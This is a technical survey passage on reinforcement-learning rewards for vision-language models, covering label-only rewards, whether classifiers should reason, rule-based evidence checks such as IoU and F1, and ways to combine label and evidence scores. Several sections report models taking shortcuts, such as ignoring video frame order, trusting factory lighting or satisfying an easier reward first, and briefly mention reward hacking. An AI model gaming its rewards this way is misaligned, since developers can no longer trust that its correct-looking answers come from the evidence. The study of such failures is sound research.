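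### When an answer-only reward does teach a model to look

The most encouraging result for answer-only rewards also comes from Ye and colleagues. They made drawings of labeled points and asked questions such as, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many drawings were paired with another drawing for which the same question had a different answer, so the model could not infer the answer from the wording alone. The reward depended only on the answer and the format.

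On drawings with more points than any in its training set, a 7-billion-parameter model found the right point and read its value in 42.5% of cases before training and 87.5% after 100 steps. Training on the same questions with gray canvases instead of drawings produced almost none of this improvement. Keeping the drawings but adding a caption from which the model could work out the answer reduced the gain after 30 steps from 32.3 to 12.0 percentage points. The reward was the same in all three conditions, but the model had to use the picture to earn it only in the first.

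For the metal part, the equivalent would be photographs of the same part with and without the scratch, taken under the same lamp. It is unknown whether the result carries over to natural photographs, since these drawings contained only points on a grid. Good data may not need to replace all the other training data. When a third of the training questions came from the new drawings and the rest from an ordinary collection, the model achieved over 80% of the improvement.

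In a longer run, Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary Geometry3K questions for 400 steps, with real images throughout. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy on a separate test of locating named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%, below the untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on that test in a shorter run, so the loss does not always occur.

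### A video model that stops following the order of events

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked Qwen3-VL-8B's use of video during training. The model answered 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames shuffled. Xu recorded how often the answer stayed the same, reasoning that a model following the events should change its answer when the frames are out of order.

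Under an answer-only reward, the share of answers that stayed the same when the frame order changed held between 75% and 78% for about 16 steps, then rose to 91% within roughly a dozen more. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The change was sudden, but the study's title overstates what the test can show. Three quarters of the answers were already unaffected by frame order before the rise. By the end, the model answered 78% of the questions correctly with both frame orders, far more than guessing would allow, so most of the questions did not require the order. The model could still see every frame and may have used their content.

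Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a correct answer did not change when the video was shuffled. A penalty of 1 lowered the share of unchanged answers to 67%, and a penalty of 2 to 48%. Fifty steps with the smaller penalty brought the share down to 60% if they began before the sudden rise, but left it between 78% and 88% if they began after the habit had formed.

Accuracy also fell, from 82% without the penalty to 61% and 55% with it. According to Xu, the shortcut had inflated the accuracy, but the penalty itself may have caused part of the drop. A right answer in the right format normally gets a reward of 1, so a penalty of 1 reduces the reward to 0 if the answer stays the same on the shuffled video. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. When a single frame is enough to answer a question, the model therefore gets more reward for a wrong answer than for a right one.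 The study tested one model and one form of penalty on video, whereas a classifier that recognises a scratch in a still photograph has no order of events to follow.

### Making the response depend on the image

Other methods push the model to use the image but do not penalize correct answers. Gao and colleagues show the model two altered copies of each training image, one with patches hidden and one with added noise. They train the model's output to change more when patches are hidden and less when noise is added. Adding this to GRPO raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 65.2% on the six benchmarks, and from 70.4% to 76.4% on four sets of questions about medical images.

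Because the patches are hidden at random, a mask may cover plain metal and leave the scratch visible. Training will still push the two outputs apart, even though the right label and the evidence for it are unchanged. The best amount of masking also depends on the images. Hiding 60% of the patches worked best for mathematics and 20% for medical images, where Gao and colleagues think heavy masking destroys small lesions.

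Token reweighting instead changes how training divides credit. Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization, a method from 2025, measures how much each token's probability changes when the image is corrupted. Responses that depend more on the image get more credit, and training updates only the tokens that depend on it most. In the metal-part example, words such as "bright line" would probably get more credit than "therefore".

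These methods reward a response for depending on the image, even if it describes the image incorrectly. For example, a response that mistakes a reflection for damage may depend heavily on the image, because hiding the reflection would change what the model writes. If the label was right, token reweighting would give extra credit to the words that call the reflection damage.

Even very strong models still invent visual details they cannot see. In a test from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. It passed only 4 of them on all three attempts, so it usually needed the visual input. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly answered no and explained that the director was too far away. A consistency reward would accept this response because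 the reason supports the answer. Rejecting it would require comparing the stated distance with the picture or a reference annotation of it.

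## Classifiers trained to answer without giving reasons

A developer can avoid unreliable reasoning by training the model to output only the label. For the scratched metal part, the whole response would be the word "defective", with no reasoning that could contradict the label and no stated evidence to check. Such classifiers take much less compute to train because they generate far fewer tokens, and some are also more accurate than classifiers that reason first.

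### An exact-match reward

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 11 image datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and satellite photographs. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on four images per class and listed possible class names in each prompt.

One prompt required a thinking process and a final answer in separate tags, with the usual rewards for format and label. The other prompt ended with "Please directly output the answer." Its reward was 1 if the entire output matched the class name exactly and 0 otherwise, with no format reward. In an early version of the study, the first method was called CLS-RL and the second No-Thinking-RL.

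Requiring an exact match discourages the model from giving reasons. A response such as "defective, because of the scratch" would receive no reward, although the verdict is right. Because a rewarded response contains only the label, training also can't reinforce a remark about a reflection along with it.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 classification datasets | 2 billion | 81.3% | 84.4% |
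| Classes absent from training, same 11 datasets | 2 billion | 79.2% | 81.9% |
| Five datasets, no class names in the prompt | 2 billion | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| Four classification datasets | 7 billion | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 7 billion | 64.6% | 59.1% |

The model without reasoning did better on nine of the 11 datasets in the first row, worse on pets and equally well on aircraft. Cars and satellite photographs account for 60% of the average difference, and the gap was under two points on several other datasets. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

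The saving in time was much larger. On ImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects, training took 94 minutes without reasoning and 1,587 minutes with it.

### Why reasoning lowered accuracy

When Li and colleagues trained classifiers to reason, the responses suddenly became much shorter at certain training steps, just as the accuracy reward rose. The small model's reasoning was often trivial, such as "This is a photo of" followed by the class name. They suspected that having to write reasoning before the label slowed learning.

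To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give the label first and then a brief explanation. It scored 80.9% on the four classification datasets, which closed about three quarters of the gap between reasoning first and not reasoning at all. An explanation after the label therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but it cannot help the model choose the label.

A second test separated the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during use. The researchers took models trained to reason and gave them an empty reasoning block, so that they had to answer immediately. On CVBench, the perception benchmark, this raised the small model's accuracy only from 70.4% to 71.7%, compared with 76.8% for its counterpart trained without reasoning. Most of the gap therefore came from training. The larger model rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, slightly above its counterpart's 80.7%, so training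 with reasoning had not reduced its accuracy when it answered directly.

On MathVista, where many answers need intermediate calculations, the larger model did better with reasoning than without it. Li and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may write more useful reasoning about images too.

### When a classifier depends on its reasoning

Whether reasoning helps also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied text classification with a 7-billion-parameter language model. To examine the role of reasoning, they chose the task that seemed to need the most reasoning, in which the model compared two versions of a sentence and named the purpose of the edit.

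Reinforcement learning from the original model reached 62.3% when the model gave its reason first and 53.3% when it gave the label first. After supervised fine-tuning on labels alone, the scores were nearly equal, at 85.6% for reason first and 85.9% for label first. The study concludes that classification works better without reasoning, but such a small difference is weak support for that. The results show more clearly that supervised examples can make reasoning unnecessary, and that a model without them may still need it.

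Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, found a similar pattern with scanned documents. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to reason before choosing among ten document types, such as letters and budgets. When they gave the trained model an empty reasoning block, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 75.9% on the ten types and from 78.7% to 58.3% on six types absent from training.

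Without its reasoning block, the model broke the format in about a third of cases and put everything inside the answer tag, so a program could not reliably extract the label. The fall in accuracy therefore includes both wrong labels and unreadable ones. A model first trained with supervised fine-tuning did not have this problem, and its accuracy on the ten types rose from 88.4% to 91.1% without reasoning. Jungo and Fischer removed the reasoning only at test time, so their result is evidence against switching it off in a model that learned to use it, but not against training without it from the start.

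Some developers let the model decide when to reason. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on examples in which they had randomly deleted half of the reasoning, then trained it using GRPO with a reward for the outcome. On an object-counting task, the model scored 98.5% with an average of 28 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 93.5% with 227. The ordinary version had no supervised stage on this task, so the gain in accuracy may not come from skipping the reasoning. Li and colleagues used only a prompt to give models a similar choice, and on a given task the models almost always reasoned or never reasoned.

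### How specific a label to reward

If the response is only a label, the developer has to decide carefully which labels count as correct, because "golden-winged warbler," "warbler" and "bird" can all be true of the same photograph.

In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) gave models separate four-option questions about the same organism at levels from kingdom to species. They trained the models to answer without reasoning, using one image for each of 9,659 species. A 3-billion-parameter model's species-level accuracy on plants rose from 39.7% to 44.4%, and the share of plants it classified correctly at every level rose from 10.9% to 17.9%.

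After training, the model therefore chose the right species but a wrong broader group for about 26% of the plants. Some of those species answers were probably lucky, since random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The reward is calculated separately for each question and does not depend on whether the answers are consistent with each other. Aligning the model's internal representations with those of a specialised biology model raised the share of plants with every level correct to 19.5%, without any written reasoning. The study did not train a version that reasons, so it shows that training without reasoning can work here, but not that it is better.

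The decision is harder if the prompt lists no options. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 bird photographs and tested it on flowers, food and pets. The model reasoned before answering, but the reward depended only on the label. A model judge classified each answer as wrong, generic, less specific, specific, more specific than the reference, or a refusal.

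Rewarding only correct labels that were at least as specific as the reference raised the share of specific answers from 38% to 52% and the share of wrong answers from 15.4% to 21.5%. Under this rule, "bird" and "eagle" both get zero reward for the warbler, so a model that is unsure of the species loses nothing by guessing.

Angheben and colleagues instead reward only the responses that match the best one in each group. If the best of ten responses is "warbler", then "warbler" earns 1 and "bird" earns 0. If one response names the exact species, "warbler" also earns 0. With this reward, 63% of answers were specific and 15.2% were wrong. A simpler scheme gave fixed partial credit, 0.75 for a less specific label and 0.5 for a generic one. It produced slightly fewer specific answers (61%) but also fewer wrong ones (12.6%). On car and aircraft models, which are harder to tell apart, wrong answers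 rose from 8.1% to 16.7% with the strict reward and to 14.5% with the adjusted one.

The same question arises with an inspector's labels, because "defective" and "scratched" can both be right for one item. A label-only reward may therefore need a model judge too, if the model can phrase its answer freely.

### What a bare label leaves out

Li and colleagues compared a model whose reasoning was not checked with one that gave no reasoning. They rewarded neither model for correct evidence, so their results do not show what would happen if a program also rewarded a box drawn around the scratch. They also measured accuracy, mostly on familiar kinds of images, but a developer may have other aims.

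Written reasons can help a person review a model's labels. An inspector who receives only the word "defective" has to search the whole part for the defect. Jungo and Fischer give examples where written reasons helped explain an error. In one, the model described a page as "possibly a ledger or a budget" and then labeled it a form, when the correct label was "budget". In another, the model's reason and label both made sense, and the reference label was wrong. But the reward did not depend on these reasons, and Jungo and Fischer did not evaluate them in detail, so an explanation that merely sounds right could mislead a reviewer who trusts it.

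The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves performance on new data. Li and colleagues' classifiers did better without reasoning, even on new classes. When the task was to draw boxes around described objects, however, the model that reasoned scored 63.1% on an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 61.8% for the model that did not, although it had no overall advantage on familiar datasets. Jungo and Fischer's model scored 78.7% on new document types, compared with 43.2% for a model fine-tuned on labels alone. Those two models differed in training method as well as reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

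Developers also need to detect shortcuts, such as judging parts by the factory lighting. They can't do this from correct labels alone. If the classifier drew boxes to mark defects, boxes on plain metal would be a warning sign. Without boxes, a developer can photograph good parts under the lamp usually used for defective ones and see whether the labels change. This test works for any classifier, but only for shortcuts the developer has thought of.

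### Reasoning can return during training

A model may still reason when its prompt is meant to prevent it. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 text models, which can reason at length but skip this stage if the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. They trained the models with GRPO on mathematical problems, keeping the empty block in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its average response also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Expressions of second thoughts, such as "wait", increased from 1.3 to 13 per response.

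The researchers tested whether the trained model was using its old reasoning mode. They identified a small part of its internal activations that differed between the two modes, then replaced that part with the original model's values while the trained model wrote its answers. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Within a group, correct responses resembled the reasoning mode slightly more than wrong ones did, and the researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers therefore also reinforced that style.

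These were text models that solved mathematical problems and could write thousands of tokens. A classifier trained with an exact-match reward loses the reward if it adds reasoning. But if the program accepts any response that contains the right class name, the model can start giving reasons again, and the reward does not check them.

### When a label-only reward is a reasonable choice

A label-only reward suits a task if people or machines will act on the label alone, the model can recognise the class without intermediate steps, and the developer has test images in which the likely shortcuts fail. One example is sorting metal parts into two bins, provided the test photographs vary in lighting and background. In such cases, training without reasoning saves time and may improve accuracy, and there is little reason to pay inspectors to draw reference boxes.

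A model that has to compare or calculate before it can answer may need to write out its reasoning. A label-only reward can still improve that reasoning, as long as no shortcut predicts the label about as well. Rewarding only the label is a weaker choice when someone will use the evidence itself, such as a worker who has to find a scratch and polish it out. Evidence checks may also be worth adding when they improve the labels, as they did in some forgery detection experiments.

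## Which kinds of evidence a rule can check

A worker who has to polish out a scratch needs to know where it is, so the developer may want to reward the box as well as the label. A rule can check the model's evidence only if it is in a form that a program can compare with a reference, and if the developer has that reference. Boxes, time intervals, lists and copied text meet the first condition, while free explanations usually don't. Every rule also lets some mistakes through and marks some good evidence as wrong.

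### Boxes and time intervals

The program scores a box or an interval by its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference, which is their overlap divided by the total area or time they cover together. Suppose a forger has replaced seconds 1.5 to 3.5 of a five-second video, and the model marks 2.0 to 4.0. The two intervals overlap for 1.5 seconds and together cover 2.5, so the IoU is 0.6.

The developer can use this number directly as a reward or set a threshold. For AI-generated video, Liu and colleagues count an interval as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.7, so this answer would get no reward. They wanted a yes-or-no score because they were comparing intervals with text explanations, which a judge marks as matching or not. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train *TextShield-R1*, a detector of altered text in images, using the IoU itself as the reward if it is above 0.5 and giving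 no reward otherwise.

A threshold keeps the model from getting credit for vague answers. Marking the whole five-second video would give an IoU of 0.4 without locating anything. But if every response in a group falls below the threshold, the model can't learn that an IoU of 0.4 is better than 0.1. This can easily happen early in training. On Qu and colleagues' test images, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average IoU of 0.001. So they first trained the model on forged photographs and fully annotated examples, and then used the reward.

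IoU also penalises the same error more heavily on small targets. The inspector's box around the scratch is 160 units wide and 60 high. If the model draws a box of the same size 30 units too low, the IoU is only 0.33, whereas the same error with a 600 by 600 box gives 0.90. Plain IoU is also 0 for any box that doesn't overlap the reference, however close it is. *DifferAD-R1* (2026), a study of industrial defects, includes the distance between the box centres and the difference in area in its IoU reward.

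Even a perfect IoU shows only that the model marked the right place. If the model draws an exact box around a scratch but calls it a dent, it still gets the full reward for the box.

### Lists of cues and cited sources

If the model names items from a known set, the program can compare two lists. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Facial-R1*, trained a model to name facial action units, which are standard muscle movements such as lowering the brow, along with the emotion. Precision is the share of the named items that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference items that the model named. The reward combines them:

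F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wu and colleagues chose F1 because it falls if the model invents a movement or misses one. F1 also gives partial credit, so the model gets useful feedback before it can produce a perfect list.

Suppose annotators found four movements in a face: a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and a raised chin. The model names the first two and adds raised lip corners. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall 2/4, so F1 is 0.57. IoU also works for lists, and here it is 0.40 because the two lists share two of five distinct movements. IoU ranks any two lists in the same order as F1 but gives lower scores for partial matches.

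| The model names | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Recall-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three movements, two of them right | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| one movement, which is right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| all 12 movements on an imagined full list | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The last column uses the formula from *Doc-V* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents. Its reward for cited pages is 3 × precision × recall / (2 × precision + recall), which gives recall more weight. That weighting makes sense when a missing page can make a question unanswerable. But in the facial example, the formula gives the highest score to the model that names every movement without looking at the face. Even under plain F1, that model scores almost as high as the one that found two real movements.

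In *DocR1*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) also score cited pages. Their model marks every page of a document as relevant or irrelevant, and the program calculates F1 for the pages marked relevant. They rejected plain accuracy because few pages usually contain the evidence. If only two of 20 pages do, a model that marks every page irrelevant is 90% accurate but has an F1 of 0. *MERIT* (2026) uses F1 for cited table cells. For misinformation that combines text and images, *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) uses IoU to measure how much the tool outputs that the model cites overlap with a reference set.

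When a rule checks cited sources, the reference list may be incomplete, as it was in *FEVER*, and a model then loses precision for citing a valid sentence that the list omits. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study of claim verification, tried to remove doubtful references before training. It kept a claim only if GPT-4o, given enough information, chose exactly the reference label and evidence. About 70% of the claims passed. The filter probably removed some claims that were difficult rather than ambiguous.

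The same problem affects intermediate results in mathematics. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) compare the result of each step with the steps of a reference solution, and they acknowledge that a valid alternative route loses credit. The score is the fraction of the model's steps that match, so irrelevant steps lower it but leaving out a necessary step does not.

### Grid positions, copied text and keywords

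A model that can't write exact coordinates may still be able to describe a position. In *IAD-R1*, a study of industrial inspection, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a program that looks for words such as "top" and "left" in the response and converts them into one cell of a 3×3 grid. The response gets 1 if this is the reference cell and 0 otherwise. Of the grid sizes they tried, 3×3 worked best, and they think finer grids add noise.

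A random guess would match the reference grid cell one time in nine, and a good answer can be marked wrong when the defect is near a grid line. If coordinates start at the top left of the photograph, the scratch is centred at (700, 330), just inside the top-right cell, and nearly half of its height lies in the cell below. If the reference is the cell containing the scratch's centre, "middle right" earns nothing, while a response about a reflection elsewhere in the top-right cell earns the full point.

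The same program gives graded credit for the defect type, from 1 for an exact match to 0.3 for a term in the same broad group, with 0.85 for a synonym. Exact matching alone would rarely reward the model, but graded credit makes the reward depend on which terms the developer considers related.

For altered documents, Qu and colleagues also reward the model for copying out the forged text. They count the single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the copy (the edit distance), divide by the length of the text, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a forger changes the total on a receipt from 1250.00 to 7250.00 and the model copies it as 1250.00. One character in seven is wrong, so the score is 0.86, even though the model misread the only digit the forger changed.

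Multimodal models tend to read text better than they locate it, so copied text can still be useful where boxes are poor. At inference, Qu and colleagues searched the output of a separate text-recognition program for the words the model had copied, and replaced the model's box with the program's. This raised the average IoU on their main test set from 42.7% to 57.8%. But if the same words appear twice in an image, the copied text alone does not identify the forged ones.

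Keywords are the loosest evidence a rule can score. *Explainable Deepfake Detection with RL Enhanced Self-Blended Images* (Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the model list signs of forgery between tags and compares them with reference keywords using ROUGE, which measures shared words. It also uses IoU to measure the overlap between the face regions the model names and the altered ones. Word overlap ignores meaning, so "blurred left eye" matches two of the three words in "blurred right eye", while "smudged" doesn't match "blurred" at all. A model may also raise its score by listing many likely words.

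Reinforcement learning with this keyword check raised the AUC of Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned detector from 0.881 to 0.882 on one dataset and from 0.804 to 0.815 on another. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher score than a random genuine one.) The team did not run the same training without the keyword check, so even the larger gain may have come from rewarding the label.

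### Where the reference comes from

People can mark the evidence by hand, but this is slow and they don't always find it. For *Skyra*, a detector of AI-generated video (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), annotators recorded the type, time and position of each visible flaw. They watched every fake next to a genuine counterpart and marked the corresponding place in the genuine video too, which helped them avoid mistaking compression damage for forgery. They still struggled to pinpoint flaws in the best fakes, and their labels for poor fakes were often noisy. The researchers used these annotations for supervised fine-tuning but not in the reward.

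Another model can produce references more cheaply. Xiong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write and then check their annotations, and kept only those that led to the known answer both times. Since the same model did both jobs, it could miss the same error twice. For their text references, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe the flaws in each fake video and Gemini-3.1-Pro filter out incorrect descriptions.

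The third source is construction, where the developer alters a real input and records the change. Liu and colleagues cut a random segment out of a five-second clip and had a video generator fill the gap using the frames on either side, so they knew the exact altered interval without annotators. Jiang and colleagues started with a real face, selected regions such as the nose or left eye, changed their colour, lighting, sharpness or position, and blended them back in.

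A developer who constructs a forgery knows where the input was changed, but that may not be where it looks wrong. Suppose a generator fills a two-second gap in a video, and the only visible flaw is a hand that is deformed for half a second. A model that marks exactly that half second gets no reward if the threshold is 0.7, because its IoU is 0.25. The method also covers only the forgeries a developer can produce. Jiang and colleagues' detector did worse than the best methods on two datasets, and they attribute this partly to forgeries in those datasets that leave no blending traces.

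### When there is nothing to point at

A part without defects has no reference box. If the model also draws no box, the overlap and the total area are both zero, so IoU is undefined.

The usual solution is to score evidence only when there should be some. Liu and colleagues drop the evidence term for genuine videos, Qu and colleagues for untouched images, and *OmniVerifier-M1* for images that match their description. For these inputs, the reasons for the label go unchecked, as they would under a label-only reward. He and colleagues normally make the label reward depend on citing enough of the reference evidence. They lift this condition for claims labeled "not enough information", but a separate reward still compares the cited evidence with the reference.

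A developer can also count an empty answer as correct when there is no evidence to cite. *HierDoc* (2026), another system for long documents, prompts the model to return an empty tag if no page contains evidence. Rewarding empty answers would add little when the model is deciding whether something is sound or defective, because nearly every "sound" response would leave out the box anyway. The scoring formula also needs a special case for when both the model's list and the reference list are empty. In *DocR1*, an empty list scores 0 even then, so a correct answer gets the same score as a wrong one.

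*Skyra* instead asks the model to name the regions it suspected and examined before it calls a video genuine. A reader can then look at the same places. But many regions of a genuine video may be worth examining, so a program can't easily determine whether the model chose the right ones.

### Rewarding the form of the evidence

In the reinforcement learning stage, the *Skyra* program counts the model's inspections without checking what they found. For a video the model calls fake, each inspection must state a type of flaw, an interval and a box. For one it calls real, the interval and box are enough. With N correctly formatted inspections, the model earns

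check reward = min(ln(1 + N), ln 4)

This gives 0.69 for one inspection, 1.10 for two and 1.39 for three or more. The program multiplies this value by 0.2 and adds 0.8 times the label reward. A box around a blank wall earns as much as one around a deformed hand, because the rule checks only the form of the evidence. Checking whether the box is in the right place requires comparing it with a reference box, for example by IoU.

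Checking form may still help. The *Skyra* model's accuracy rose from 90.11% before reinforcement learning to 91.02% after it, but was 90.05% when the researchers replaced the check reward with an ordinary format reward. The difference between the two rewards is about one point, and the model had already learned from human annotations what a good inspection looks like. The test measured label accuracy, but not whether the extra inspections found real flaws.

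A reward's name may not show what it checks. The "consistency reward" in *IAD-R1* checks only for the right pattern of tags, with a location and defect type for faulty parts and neither for sound ones. It does not compare the reasoning with the answer. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a text-only research assistant, a rule calculates the share of citations that refer to a stored source, and a separate model judge rates whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all.

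### Boxes compared with explanations in words

A model judge can also score evidence for which no reference exists. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), the judge is given the question, the correct answer and image crops of the regions the model cited. It rates from 0 to 5 how well the crops support the correct answer and how fully they cover what the answer requires. These ratings serve as precision and recall without anyone having to draw reference boxes.

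*OmniVerifier-M1* tested whether it matters if a rule or a judge checks the evidence when both have references. The researchers trained two models to decide whether an image matches its description and, if not, to identify the error. One version of each model identified the error by drawing a box, which a rule scored by its IoU with the reference box. The other wrote an explanation, and a 4-billion-parameter language model judged whether it meant the same as the reference explanation. All versions trained for 80 steps with DAPO on 16 GPUs, using a joint reward for the label and the evidence.

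| | OmniVerifier-7B, boxes | OmniVerifier-7B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, boxes | Qwen3-VL-8B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before this training | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| Accuracy after | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| Time to score one sample | 0.021 ms | 20.2 ms | 0.021 ms | 20.2 ms |
| Time per training step | 8.13 min | 10.27 min | 8.74 min | 11.08 min |
| Memory per GPU | 48.6 GB | 56.9 GB | 49.9 GB | 58.3 GB |
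| Average response length | 384 tokens | 340 tokens | 516 tokens | 488 tokens |

According to the study's summary, boxes "outperform" text explanations, but accuracy differs by only 0.001 in each of two comparisons, with text ahead in one and boxes in the other. The evidence that boxes save time is much stronger. The rule scored a sample almost a thousand times faster than the judge, but scoring is a small part of training, so each step was only about a fifth shorter. This saved roughly three hours over the whole run.

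The researchers also argue that boxes prevent reward hacking. The nearly equal accuracies give no sign that the models trained on text exploited their judge, although 80 steps may be too few for that to happen. The comparison had no label-only version, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from checking either kind of evidence. Its cost figures cover only training, and a developer who has to pay inspectors to draw the reference boxes could easily spend more than the rule saves.

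## How the evidence score is combined with the label

A program scores the label and the evidence, and the developer decides how the two scores affect training. This choice matters most for a response that correctly labels a scratched part "defective" but draws its box around a reflection instead of the scratch. Some designs still reward this response, and others discourage it as strongly as a wrong label.

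Suppose the model writes eight responses about the scratched part. Six correctly label it "defective", but only two of them draw a correct box, while four box a reflection. The last two give the label "sound" and draw no box. Let ℓ be the label score, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Let e be the evidence score, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 otherwise. Let q be the average of e over the responses with the right label, which is 1/3 here.

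The table compares the label-only reward with three ways of merging the two scores. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages.

| Design | Reward | Right label, good box (2 responses) | Right label, bad box (4 responses) | Wrong label (2 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | ℓ | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Adding | ℓ + e | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Gating | ℓ × e | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
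| Redistribution | ℓ × (1 + e − q) | +1.54 | −0.14 | −1.26 |

In a fourth design, the developer trains the model on the label and the evidence as separate tasks, so no single reward combines them.

### Adding the scores

When the program adds the scores, the three kinds of response earn 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so training neither encourages nor discourages a right label with a bad box. A developer who wants to keep encouraging such responses can give the evidence a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.2, the advantages are +0.85, +0.43 and −1.71, which are close to those from the label-only reward but still favour correct boxes. Facial-R1, the emotion recognition model, also adds its rewards.

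When all eight labels are right, giving the evidence a small weight no longer limits its influence. The rewards then differ only in the evidence, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies even a small difference. If two of the eight boxes are correct, those two responses get advantages of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whatever the weight. Gating and redistribution give the same advantages in such a group, so the three designs differ only when a group contains both right and wrong labels.

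Adding the two scores also rewards good evidence when the label is wrong. If one of the two "sound" responses had boxed the scratch and dismissed it as dirt, it would score one point, the same as a "defective" response with a box around the reflection. Both would get an advantage of −0.21, so the advantage would not distinguish them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of information in text models trained on several rewards at once.

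Their experiments also show that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first. They rewarded models for solving mathematical problems and for keeping each response within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while its score for correct answers initially fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

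When the length reward was given only for correct answers, the larger model's accuracy on AIME problems under ordinary GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. This is a form of gating, in which the model receives the easier reward only if it earns the harder one.

### Gating one score on the other

Whether the label or the evidence score is easier to earn depends on how the evidence is checked. A model can guess a two-way label correctly half the time but will rarely guess an exact bounding box, so the label is easier when the check requires a box. A check that only counts the cues a response lists may be easier to satisfy than the label.

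The strict gate in the table gives a reward only when both the label and the box are correct. A correct label with a bad box gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong label. If none of the eight boxes is correct, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the photograph, not even that the part is defective. This can happen often early in training.

A strict gate may also bias the model's labels. Sound parts have no defect box to check, so the model gets the full reward for labeling them "sound". On defective parts, it gets no reward for the right label unless it also locates the defect. Early in training, the model may learn when to answer "sound" much faster than when to answer "defective". Veri-R1, the claim verification model, also uses a gate.

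A milder gate always pays something for the right label. Li and colleagues, in *StructReward*, use this reward for mathematical and scientific questions about images:

R = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · answer + 0.75 · answer · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistency)

"Steps" is the share of the model's intermediate results that match a reference solution, and "consistency" is 1 if the last intermediate result agrees with the final answer. The program counts matching steps only when the answer is right, so they cannot make up for a wrong answer. For the metal part, with e in place of "steps" and no consistency bonus, the formula gives advantages of +1.67, −0.33 and −1.00. A right label with a bad box still gets a negative advantage, but one much closer to zero than that of a wrong label.

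Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, compared a mild and a strict gate on questions about where things are in images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two quality scores. A judge model decided whether the reasoning led to the answer, and a rule compared the boxes in the reasoning with reference boxes. The two rewards were

mild: 1/3 · answer + 1/3 · answer · consistency + 1/3 · format · boxes

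strict: 1/2 · answer · consistency + 1/2 · format · boxes

Although the mild version is called additive and the strict one multiplicative, both gate the consistency score on the answer and add the box score whether or not the answer is right. Accuracy across seven benchmarks was 65.2% with the answer and format rewards alone, 65.0% with the mild version and 63.5% with the strict one. The share of inconsistent responses was 26.1%, 4.2% and 19.6%, respectively. The strict version was therefore worse than the mild one on both measures. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the gate depended on the boxes instead of consistency.

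### Redistributing the reward among right labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues wanted the evidence to affect training without reducing the total reward for right labels. In their method, Evidence-Guided Reward Redistribution, the responses with the right label share a fixed total, and those with better evidence get more of it. For a fake video, the reward is

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · ℓ · (1 + e − q)

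For genuine videos, the term e − q drops out.

Excluding the format reward, a response with the right label earns 1 + 1 − 1/3 = 5/3 if it draws a correct box around the scratch and 2/3 if the box is bad. A response with the wrong label earns 0. Two responses at 5/3 and four at 2/3 total 6, the same as six responses with the right label would earn under a label-only reward.

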